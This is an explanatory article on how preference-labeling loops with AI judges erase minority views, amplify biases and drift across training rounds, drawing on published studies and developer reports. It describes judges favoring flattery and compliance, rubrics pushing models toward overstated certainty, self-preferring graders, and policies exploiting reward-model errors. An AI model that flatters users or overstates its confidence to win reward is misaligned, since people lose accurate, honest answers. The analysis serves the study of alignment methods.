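Many questions have no correct answer for a judge to pick because people disagree. Suppose a user asks whether to tell her sister about her brother-in-law's affair, and 70 people in 100 prefer the answer that recommends telling her, while 30 prefer the one that declines to advise. A labeling loop can lose the views of those 30 people in three places. A vote turns the split into one label. Training then pushes the policy past a 70% preference for the majority answer, toward giving it every time. The next judge learns only from the resulting labels and answers, which contain no sign that anyone disagreed.

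### From a split to one label

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two collections of human preferences. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000, each compared by three to five. People disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

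The researchers read samples of these contested pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, an unclear request in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from taste or from different readings of the request.

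Developers usually give a pair that judges disagree on the majority's label. HelpSteer2 leaves pairs with high disagreement out of its public version. By the majority-vote calculation given earlier, if three judges vote in every round, a view that 30% of judges hold at the start falls below 1% in four rounds.

A model can underrepresent minority views even without majority voting. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. Participants reported whether they held a minority opinion. When language models summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question, every model represented the minority opinions less well than the others.

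### Preference collapse

Suppose a reward model reproduced the 70/30 split exactly. The policy trained on it would usually still not match the split, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The cause is the penalty that standard RLHF imposes for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two answers, the optimum is:

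share after training = (s × q) / (s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q))

*s* is the starting model's share for one of the answers, counting only those two, and *q* is the share implied by the reward model's scores divided by β, the penalty strength. This is the rule from the sycophancy example, written in shares instead of odds. The table applies it with β = 1 and a reward model that gives the popular answer 70%.

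| Starting model's share for the popular answer | Share after training | Share left for the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 70% | 84% | 16% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 10% | 21% | 79% |

With β at 1, the policy matches people's preferences only if the starting model was evenly split. In the last row, most people prefer an answer that the policy still rarely gives, so the distortion is toward whichever answer the starting model gave more often, whether or not most people prefer it. If the starting share is 0 or 100%, no reward can change it. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

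A weaker penalty also amplifies small preferences, as in the earlier example of headings. Without a penalty, the policy would always give the majority's answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it.

Under continual training, the tilt would compound, as in the sycophancy example. If the split started even, with the reward fixed at 70/30 and β at 1, the minority's share would fall to 30% after one round, then to 16%, 7% and 3%. These figures extend the formula to a case the researchers did not run, since they trained each model in a single pass.

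They looked for collapse in two real models, Llama 2 7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they generated two answers and compared the probabilities that the starting model gave them. Each answer's share of the pair's combined probability was mostly close to 0 or 100%, while the reward model's shares were spread more evenly. They suspect that answer length explains this, because a longer text usually has a far lower probability than a shorter one.

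The measurement is weak evidence about opinions because it compares two particular wordings, and a policy can express the same view in many ways. A 99/1 split between two texts could accompany a much more even split between the views they express. Better evidence on opinions comes from the experiment described earlier, in which Liu and colleagues trained models on survey answers and found that an imbalance in the data grew, though that experiment also covered single rounds.

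### How judges treat contested pairs

The formula assumes that the reward model predicts how people split, but most reward models don't. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on either majority labels or each person's vote as a separate example. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave the preferred answer an average 79% chance of winning, compared with 67% for the model trained on individual votes. But both models favored one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

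A further test checked whether a small reward gap could identify a contested pair. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two large published reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref. Keeping every vote therefore didn't help as long as the model had to give its judgment as a single number. A gap of zero can mean that everyone finds two answers equally good or that half the people strongly prefer each one.

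Judges that compare answers directly have the same problem. The next table shows how often a judge given a widely used comparison prompt picked a winner instead of calling a tie.

| How people voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that one answer was better | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

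The judge could often recognize a tie, but it treated the most divided pairs like pairs with a clear winner. It also consistently favored compliance. When people disagreed about whether a model should answer or refuse, the judge picked the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. The researchers predicted which 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a model, would be most divisive. Of these, 21 involved this kind of disagreement, and the judge preferred compliance on every one. A developer who had decided that a model should refuse whenever some users would consider compliance unsafe would lose points for following that policy. In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, continual DPO amplified this kind of consistent preference in a loop.

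Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured similar leanings by rewriting answers to change mainly one feature. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The human majority favored the more flattering version about half the time, while three commercial models acting as judges favored it about 75% to 85% of the time. Across five features, the preferences of reward models and judges conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Small tilts in the training data may explain some of this. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. The trained models favored jargon so strongly that they conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the test pairs.

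A judge's stated confidence seldom indicates that people would disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) asked a judge to predict how people's answers would divide on ChaosNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, chosen because people disagree on them. The judge's error was three times the minimum expected from sampling a limited number of people, yet its average confidence was above 90 out of 100. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found average confidence above 95% on yes-or-no relevance judgments, whether they were right or wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge reported the highest confidence on 69 comparisons of stories. It agreed with people on 97% of the comparisons where they were also most confident and on about 67% of those where they were unsure, though there were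 few of these.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say", and they were less certain on questions where three human annotators agreed less. Having that option may have helped, but the judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could also call a tie. The type of question may matter more, since a model may have read many legal arguments on both sides but has no comparable record of how people divide over two chatbot answers. A training loop that kept the "unknown" verdicts could pass some of this uncertainty on to the next labeler.

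Some evaluations reward judges for giving consistent verdicts, even where human experts disagree. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a study of Russian-speaking models, computes a "verdict confidence" that is higher when verdicts on an item agree. Three people choosing at random among three labels would score about 0.63. If the judge scores higher than the human experts, the study concludes that it can resolve their disagreements in line with the majority and serve as an independent evaluator. A developer who chose judges this way would favor those that discard minority judgments.

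All of these results describe existing judges, most of them trained at least partly on human preferences. None of the researchers trained a second judge on the first one's verdicts about contested items. The claim that the second judge would be more certain than the first is therefore an inference, although the arithmetic of both voting and training supports it.

### Similar answers from different models

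A judge can favor an unusual answer only if the policy writes one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests based on real chats, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, with 1 as the maximum similarity. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

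Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures need a better comparison. The original reference point was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, which any two answers on the same topic will exceed. They instead compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded the threshold of 0.8. The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its reference point as unsuited for a matched comparison.

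There is no usable sample of human answers for comparison. Rivers are among the oldest metaphors for time, and people might repeat them as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample but suspected that language models had written most of it, so they did not use it.

They also dispute the best-known example, in which the models' metaphors for time appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. They had a language model label the metaphors in 750 new answers from 15 models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and many less common metaphors made up the rest. In the original answers, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Much of the variety in the new answers came from five models that tended to list several metaphors instead of choosing one.

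This matters in a loop because the judge usually sees only a few candidates. If each of four answers had an 80.5% chance of using the river, all four would use it 42% of the time, and no preference pair from those sets could train the policy toward an alternative. Rewording the request can help somewhat. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

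Both papers compare finished models at one point in time, so they cannot show whether the models are becoming more alike or whether AI labels are responsible. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by synthetic data as possible causes and leave the question to future work.

### Legitimate minorities and rare mistakes

Rare answers are sometimes correct and necessary, but a system that learns from frequency protects them no more than it protects typing errors. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) gives an example from machine translation. The English word "president" can become *président* or *présidente* in French, depending on the person's gender. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, translation systems overused the masculine form, and the feminine plural, *présidentes*, disappeared completely.

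Vanmassenhove expects minority languages and languages with many word endings to lose the most variety, and suggests that the dominance of English in benchmarks may hide this loss. She also warns against comparing one AI text with one human text, because a model trained on millions of writers can use a wider vocabulary than any one of them, even though a large collection of its texts varies less than a large collection of theirs. Her position paper reports no new experiments, and the translation systems imitated text with no judge involved. She acknowledges that some researchers would call the loss of variety useful standardization.

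In a labeling loop, vote counts alone can't distinguish a legitimate minority view from a mistake. Suppose ten people compare two answers about the dose of a medicine, and three choose the wrong one because they misread the unit. Ten people also compare the two answers about the sister, and three prefer the one that declines to advise, because they think outsiders should stay out of a marriage. Both votes are seven to three, so any rule that uses only the counts must treat them alike, whether it keeps the majority's label, records 70%, or drops the pair.

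Keeping the split is therefore not always an improvement, because a policy that matched it perfectly would give the wrong dose 30% of the time. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar point about human labels. It argues against keeping every label, because labeling data always contain some noise, but also against treating disagreements on subjective tasks as arbitrary.

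The aggregated label no longer contains the information needed to tell the two cases apart. A developer could ask the same people again, since people often correct a careless misreading but usually keep a conviction. The developer could also check whether the same people dissent together on related questions, ask for their reasons, or look up the dose. Once the loop has kept only the majority's label, no later judge can make these checks for that item.

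When an AI panel is one judge grading the same pair ten times, a seven-to-three split measures how much that judge's answers vary, which may be unrelated to how many people would disagree. In the ChaosNLI experiment, neither the judge's confidence nor the spread of its predictions indicated where it was wrong about people's judgments.

### Labels that keep the split

Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of reactions to each answer instead of one score. One version predicts an average and a variance, where a high variance means people are likely to disagree about the answer. Another predicts how many people would give each score from 1 to 5. On the test of spotting contested pairs, the first version scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the second scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models scored 0.49 or less. The first version also predicted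 people's preferences about as accurately as the best ordinary models.

These scores are only moderately better than guessing. The paper suggests using such a model to remove contested examples or handle them separately. Removal would keep models in the loop from learning a false consensus, but the policy would keep its existing leaning. The paper uses one such model to identify divisive prompts in a benchmark but does not train a policy with the new reward models.

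Xiao and colleagues change the training objective instead. They replace the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for variety, equal to the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. At the optimum, if the reward model splits 70/30 between two answers, the policy does too. This objective does not produce natural language when applied to every possible text, so they use it only for answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest. The distance between the policy's split and the reward model's, which is zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

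Matching the reward model more closely did not always make output more varied. With β at 0.1 on Llama 2, the paper's measure of diversity was 0.92 under standard training and 0.82 to 0.90 under the new method, while the average answer grew from 131 to as many as 256 tokens. Because the method matches the reward model rather than people, a reward model that treats a contested pair as settled would produce a policy that does the same.

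In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026), a model trained on its own most common answers to math problems lost accuracy as false consensus built up. Adding a training signal from the minority answers slowed the decline, though it did not match a filter that used the correct answers. The minority answers helped limit overconfidence without anyone having to judge whether they were right. However, the experiment followed training steps within one run, and the problems had answer keys.

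No published experiment appears to have carried human disagreement through several rounds of a labeling loop. CREAM comes closest. It softened its labels over several rounds, but by the same amount for every pair, whether or not people disagree about the question.

A direct test would need many human judgments on every item, so that researchers could compare each round's judge with the original human split. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 per item, enough to distinguish a 70/30 split from near unanimity. But their data cover only 50 prompts, which would be too few for both training and testing.

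## What developers report about such loops in released models

The loops described so far were experiments, mostly on small models, but some companies have used similar loops to train models they released. Meta collected new human labels in repeated rounds for Llama 2. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Skywork AI have since given much of the labeling to language models. They describe their methods in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), *DeepSeekMath-V2* and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table covers how these companies label tasks that have no answer key.

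| Model | Who labels | How verdicts combine | Does the labeler change during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | The model itself, following written principles | Votes | Not stated |
| Kimi K2 | The model itself, using rubrics | Pairwise comparisons produce a ranking | Yes, continuously |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | A group of language models, then also its own reward model | Repeated verdicts within each model, then across models | Yes, for eight rounds, then no |
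| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A proof verifier | More checking for harder proofs | Yes, in turn with the prover |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The model itself, using rubrics | Not stated | Yes, together with the policy |

### Votes from the model in training

DeepSeek scored DeepSeek-V3's math and programming answers with rules and test suites where it could. For creative writing and similar tasks, it trained a reward model from earlier checkpoints of DeepSeek-V3. It also used DeepSeek-V3's own votes as feedback, following the Constitutional AI approach.

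DeepSeek tested this judge, DeepSeek-V3, on RewardBench. A single verdict was right on 87.0% of pairs, averaged over four categories, and the majority of six verdicts was right on 89.6%. Voting added 4.9 points on reasoning, 2.8 on difficult chat, 2.5 on safety and nothing on ordinary chat. As with any single judge that votes repeatedly, the remaining errors are probably ones it makes consistently.

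DeepSeek-V3's developers write that self-feedback significantly improved the model in subjective evaluations, but they give no figure for its effect. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 70.0%, compared with 50.5% for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V2.5. But DeepSeek-V3 also had nearly three times as many parameters and different training data, and GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

The developers ran with-and-without comparisons for other design choices, such as training on answers from their reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. In that test, they also found that answers on a math benchmark nearly doubled in length. The same comparison for self-feedback could have shown whether it improved open-ended answers or mostly lengthened them.

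An outside study suggests one bias that such a judge could pass on. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 graded how well answers from three models met the user's goal. Depending on the prompt style, its average scores were 4.92 to 5.00 for DeepSeek's answers and 3.67 to 4.48 for Qwen's and Kimi's. The researchers interpret this as self-preference, but a single judge's scores cannot separate favoritism from a real difference in quality.

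The near-perfect scores also hid differences between the prompt styles the study compared. When the researchers removed DeepSeek's answers, the standardized difference between two of the styles rose from 0.37 to 0.50. The Meta-Rewarding judge had a similar problem once its scores neared the maximum.

### Training the judge alongside the policy

DeepSeek trained DeepSeekMath-V2 by alternating between improving a proof verifier and using it to train the prover. As the proofs got harder, DeepSeek spent more computation on verifying each one and trained the verifier further on the resulting labels, without human annotation. The verifier's own labels therefore affected how it judged later proofs.

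*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes a second check, called meta-verification, that mainly reduces the number of faults the verifier invents. If the verifier overlooks a gap in a proof, meta-verification has no reported fault to examine. The developers call the cycle sustainable and cite strong results on competition mathematics. Those results are good evidence that the prover improved, but weaker evidence that the verifier's labels stayed accurate on proofs that no person graded.

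For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with DeepSeek-V4 itself. The model scores its own answers with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to score. The study of image models called this arrangement judge rewriting. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the method gives highly robust scoring and superior performance with a minimal set of human annotations. The description of the method includes no measurements for either claim and does not explain how those annotations constrain the judge.

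DeepSeek trained several specialist models this way, each for one domain, then merged more than ten of them into the final model by distillation. The final model writes text and learns to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token. A bias in only one specialist might stay within that specialist's domain, but a preference that all of them picked up from their shared origins would carry over to the final model.

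### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI first trained Kimi K2 to grade answers, using public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each general prompt and then compared them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics describe qualities such as clarity, and others forbid specific tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question or explaining why the answer is good. When grading, the model is allowed to weigh the rubrics against its "internal priors", so its built-in leanings can influence the result. In iterated learning, such leanings pull a chain of judges away from the human standard.

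Moonshot also continuously updated the critic with results from tasks that have external checks. It claims this grounds the critic's subjective judgments in verifiable data. Practice on math problems could plausibly help a critic notice a wrong sum in an essay, but it is less clear how such practice would teach the critic when an answer about a family dispute should express doubt. In its description of the method, Moonshot does not compare this critic with one that did not receive the updates.

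The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* acknowledges in an appendix that Moonshot's rubrics may favor confident answers even on ambiguous or subjective questions. The rubrics penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single direct recommendation, so the model may overstate its certainty. On the question about the sister, where people split 70/30, the rubrics would favor an answer that picks one side.

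The training algorithm could make this preference compound. Moonshot's objective is at its minimum when, for each answer,

log(new probability / old probability) = (reward − average reward) / τ

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for change, and "old" refers to the previous version of the policy. As in the earlier example of headings, a constant bonus then multiplies the odds in every update. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a confident answer earns 0.02 more than an equally good cautious one and τ is 0.1. If updates reached that minimum, one would multiply the odds of the confident answer by 1.22 and ten by 7.4. Moonshot also mixed hand-picked examples into the training, which would restrain the drift if they included suitably cautious answers.

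Moonshot used a firmer safeguard for answer length that doesn't depend on the critic's opinion. It set a token limit for each type of task, and cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it.

By July 17, 2025, Kimi K2 also ranked fifth overall on LMArena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers, based on more than 3,000 votes. The loop therefore did not produce a model that these users disliked. But if users also prefer confident answers, they would be rewarding the flaw that Moonshot described. Kimi K2 answered 31.0% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, but that score doesn't show how confidently it gave its wrong answers.

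### A reward model that filters its own training data

Skywork offers eight reward models that other developers can use to train policies. Liu, Zeng and colleagues built the training data in two stages.

The first stage had eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. In each round, they trained a reward model on pairs labeled by language models and tested it on pairs labeled by people. For each test pair, they then looked for similar unlabeled pairs. They took eight if the reward model had been wrong and fewer if it had been right, depending on its confidence. For example, they took three if it had been right with 70% confidence. Several language models labeled these new pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in their prompts.

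The second stage covered tens of millions of public pairs that had no human labels, and it added none. One filter kept every pair on which the best reward model agreed with the existing label and sent the rest to the language models. The reward model counted as agreeing if its confidence in that label was above 0.5, the lowest possible threshold for a choice between two answers. If the original labeler and the reward model both favored longer answers, a pair wrongly labeled in favor of the longer answer passed unchecked. A stricter filter also required agreement from a separate reward model trained only on human-verified pairs, and about 5 million pairs passed it.

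The largest of these reward models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. It was also less biased by style than one of Skywork's previous models. On RM-Bench, it was right 97.0% of the time when style favored the better answer and 86.5% when style favored the worse one, while the previous model scored 88.9% and 42.1%. Relying on models for most of the labeling therefore did not make style bias worse here. However, the new model scored 81.2 on a category that tests whether a model treats equally good answers alike, while the best rival scored 90.6.

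Human judgment seems to explain much of the success. In the first round, filtering a batch of new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points to the score they achieved alone.

The human labels also depended on models. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, while labels from annotators who also had search engines, AI assistants and notes written by a language model improved it by 3.2 points. Skywork did not let annotators rely fully on AI, and people made the final decisions, but an error in the notes could still influence both the model labels and the human labels meant to check them.

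These comparisons cover only the first round, so the gains don't establish whether language models had become better or worse labelers by the eighth. Liu, Zeng and colleagues call a test of the whole pipeline "infeasible due to its recursive nature and long annotation intervals".

Their benchmark analysis also weakens the evidence for DeepSeek-V3's judge. Among 31 leading open reward models, higher RewardBench scores, from about 80 to above 90, did not reliably come with higher scores on newer benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3's gain from voting fell within that range.

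### A verbal habit that spread across OpenAI's models

The clearest disclosure of drift is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

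OpenAI found that ChatGPT's goblin mentions clustered in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The company then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

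The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers contained the words, the model wrote them more often, and developers then used some of its outputs as later training examples. The company found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it had never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

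OpenAI does not state whether a language model supplied the reward, so this may not strictly have been a labeling loop. It also did not measure how much of the growth came from reused outputs and how much from the reward. Still, the case shows that a small, consistent reward can spread a trait beyond the setting where it was rewarded, and that reused outputs can pass the trait to the next model.

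The goblin problem was also unusually easy to catch. Goblins are rare in ordinary conversation, so people noticed them and software could count them, and using the Nerdy personality as a comparison group helped identify the cause. Kimi K2's rubrics applied to general prompts, so a drift toward overconfidence would have no telltale word and no obvious comparison group.

### What developers' reports leave out

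Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that outsiders know about industrial practice only from what laboratories publish. The five pipelines above come from three Chinese companies that publish their models' weights along with detailed reports, so they may not represent other developers. Developers can also stop disclosing training details from one version to the next. Moonshot did not reveal the training data or methods for Kimi K2.6, a 2026 successor to Kimi K2, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still trains the critic the same way.

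Reports on released models also leave out many of the failures, because a developer that saw a loop ruin a model would probably repair or abandon it before release. The released models' high scores are good evidence that a loop can be part of a successful training pipeline, usually alongside human data and external checks. But they don't reliably show how often such loops fail, or whether the same model would have been better without one.

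Slow drift is especially easy to miss because developers usually compare a new model with its predecessor and current rivals. Suppose 30% of a model's answers overstate their certainty, and each release adds three points. If a developer checks 500 answers from each of two successive releases, the measured difference has a standard error of about three points, so a single increase would look like noise. After five releases the share would be 45%, and comparing the newest model with the first on the same prompts would reveal the increase.

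## Adding fresh human labels in every round

The companies described in the previous section used human labels sparingly and left most of the repeated judging to models. An older approach is to have people compare the current policy's answers in every round, which ties the loop back to human judgment.

### Why old labels lose their value

Suppose people compared thousands of answers to questions like the one about basil when the policy still wrote two or three sentences per answer. A few rounds later, the policy writes a page with headings and a closing offer of help. Few of the old labels compare two such pages, so the reward model has to extrapolate from short answers.

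Training then favors answers that the reward model overrates when it extrapolates. If a developer samples 16 equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of half a point, the top-scoring answer will be overrated by about 0.9 points on average. The reward model is therefore least reliable on the answers that training makes more common.

Anthropic ran into this problem before it developed Constitutional AI. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with 52-billion-parameter models and choose the better of two replies at each turn. A reward model trained on the helpfulness choices predicted held-out choices with well-calibrated probabilities. But reward models became less accurate on pairs where both answers scored high. Such answers are harder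 to tell apart, were rare in the data, and have similar scores.

The researchers also split their comparisons into two halves and fitted a separate reward model to each. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first rated the policy more highly than the second. The researchers acknowledge that this test can miss mistakes that both reward models learn.

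### Weekly batches at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's remedy was to train the best policy it could, have crowdworkers compare that policy's answers, and add the new comparisons to the old ones. It then trained new reward models and policies on the combined data. It repeated this about once a week for roughly five weeks, training a new model each round instead of continuing from the last one.

The table shows the three sources of helpfulness comparisons, and how often the final reward model agreed with people on held-out pairs from each.

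| Who wrote the answers | Comparisons | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| The starting model, with an early reward model picking the best of several answers | 52,000 | 70% |
| Policies after RLHF, updated weekly | 22,000 | 67% |

Agreement is lowest on the newest answers, even though the reward model had trained on comparisons of that kind. Bai and colleagues conclude that better answers are harder to rank. Fresh labels therefore give a judge some evidence about answers it would otherwise have to guess about, but they don't keep its accuracy constant as the policy improves.

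To test whether this evidence helps, the researchers trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. People supplied every label in both runs, so the experiment isolates the benefit of labeling newer answers and does not compare human labels with AI labels. Crowdworkers also did both the labeling and the final scoring, so answers that appealed to a bias they shared would have counted as improvements.

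RLHF tends to narrow the range of answers a policy gives, which would also give people less varied answers to compare. Anthropic partly countered this by having crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once.

Meta used the same approach on a much larger scale. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and recorded how strong their preference was. Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions of its chat model. It considered new batches necessary because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly when the policy's answers change and the reward model isn't trained on new data.

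According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta began with about 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout. It found no harm from them and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. Meta also came to reuse older data when training the policy. Up to the third version, each policy trained only on answers sampled from the previous version, and the third became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions and credits this with fixing the problem, though it gives no figures.

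Meta's reward models improved as it added batches of human labels, and their accuracy was still rising when it stopped. The final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of Meta's own test pairs, compared with 58.6% for GPT-4 prompted as a judge with no further training. The reward model agreed on 80.7% of pairs where annotators found one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. The share of these close or unsure pairs grew over Meta's 14 batches. As a policy improves, a typical new comparison provides less information, so a developer needs more of them to learn the same amount.

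In both companies' projects, people rather than language models chose the preferred answers. The projects show that new human comparisons help a reward model follow a changing policy, but not whether they can also correct errors in a chain of AI labelers. That should depend partly on the share of labels that come from humans.

### How large the human share must be

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the answer depends on. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels in one round's training data. A judge trained on those labels gets a × e + b of its own labels wrong, where *a* is the amplification of errors it inherited and *b* is the rate of new errors. In the next round, people supply a share *h* of the labels and get e_H of them wrong. The new error rate is:

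e′ = (1 − h)(a × e + b) + h × e_H

Inherited errors fade only if (1 − h) × a is below 1. If each judge amplifies inherited errors by 10%, so that a = 1.1, this requires a human share above 9.1%. The error rate then settles at:

[(1 − h) × b + h × e_H] / [1 − (1 − h) × a]

The table uses a = 1.1, b = 2% and e_H = 5%. It starts from human labels, so 5% of the labels are wrong at the outset.

| Human share of labels | Wrong labels after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Settles at |
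|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 45% | no limit |
| 10% | 16% | 27% | above 100% |
| 20% | 13% | 17% | 22% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

A settled error rate above 100% is impossible, so a value that high means the loop fails before it settles. A human share of 10% meets the stability condition but is still useless in the long run. The loop needs a human share of about 13.5% to settle below 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. Even at 20%, the labels end up with more than four times the error rate of human labels.

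Nobody has measured *a* for a real labeling loop, and it probably differs by type of error. Scattered mistakes may partly cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found for majority votes on math problems, which would put *a* below 1. With a = 0.9, the loop would settle at 20% without human labels and at 9% with a human share of 20%. A preference for long answers could have an *a* well above 1 under continual training, so the same human share could control most errors while length bias kept growing. The formula also treats *a* as constant, but in a loop with voting it would change as the judges crossed the tipping point.

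A direct test would run several loops that differed only in their share of human labels. The nearest published experiment varies the quality of feedback instead. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) trained models on math problems using DPO with comparisons from a small, error-prone model, from a checker that always identified the better answer, or from an even mix of the two.

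With the reliable checker, the policy improved most when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. As the share of reliable comparisons fell, a weak penalty did more damage, and the policy improved only with a suitably strong one. In a labeling loop, more reliable labels should let a developer use a weaker penalty in each round. A developer who reduces the share of human labels without changing the penalty may train the policy too heavily on the judge's mistakes.

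Human data also limit drift when models imitate text. In the political news experiments by Wang and colleagues, slant rose much less when people wrote each round's new articles than when the model did. The experiments didn't mix the two sources within a round, so they don't show how much human text would have been enough.

Recent practice offers little guidance on what share of the labels should come from people, and Skywork compared human and model filtering only in its first round. Groups with less money often do without new human labels. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) consider repeated human feedback usually infeasible for open-source developers, so in *RLHF Workflow* they train a reward model on public preference data and use it in place of human labelers.

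### Choosing what people label

A developer who can pay people to label only a small share of the pairs has to choose which ones. Choosing pairs on which AI judges disagree finds many wrong labels, but it misses any pair on which all the judges make the same mistake.

Suppose three judges label 10,000 pairs. They split on 1,500, and the majority is wrong on 40% of these, or 600 pairs. They agree on the other 8,500 and are wrong on 6% of them, or 510 pairs. The developer can buy 1,000 human labels, which we assume for now are always right.

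| How the developer spends 1,000 labels | Errors corrected | Of these, errors that all judges shared |
|---|---|---|
| All on split verdicts | 400 | 0 |
| All on randomly chosen pairs | 111 | 51 |
| 800 on split verdicts, 200 on random unanimous ones | 332 | 12 |

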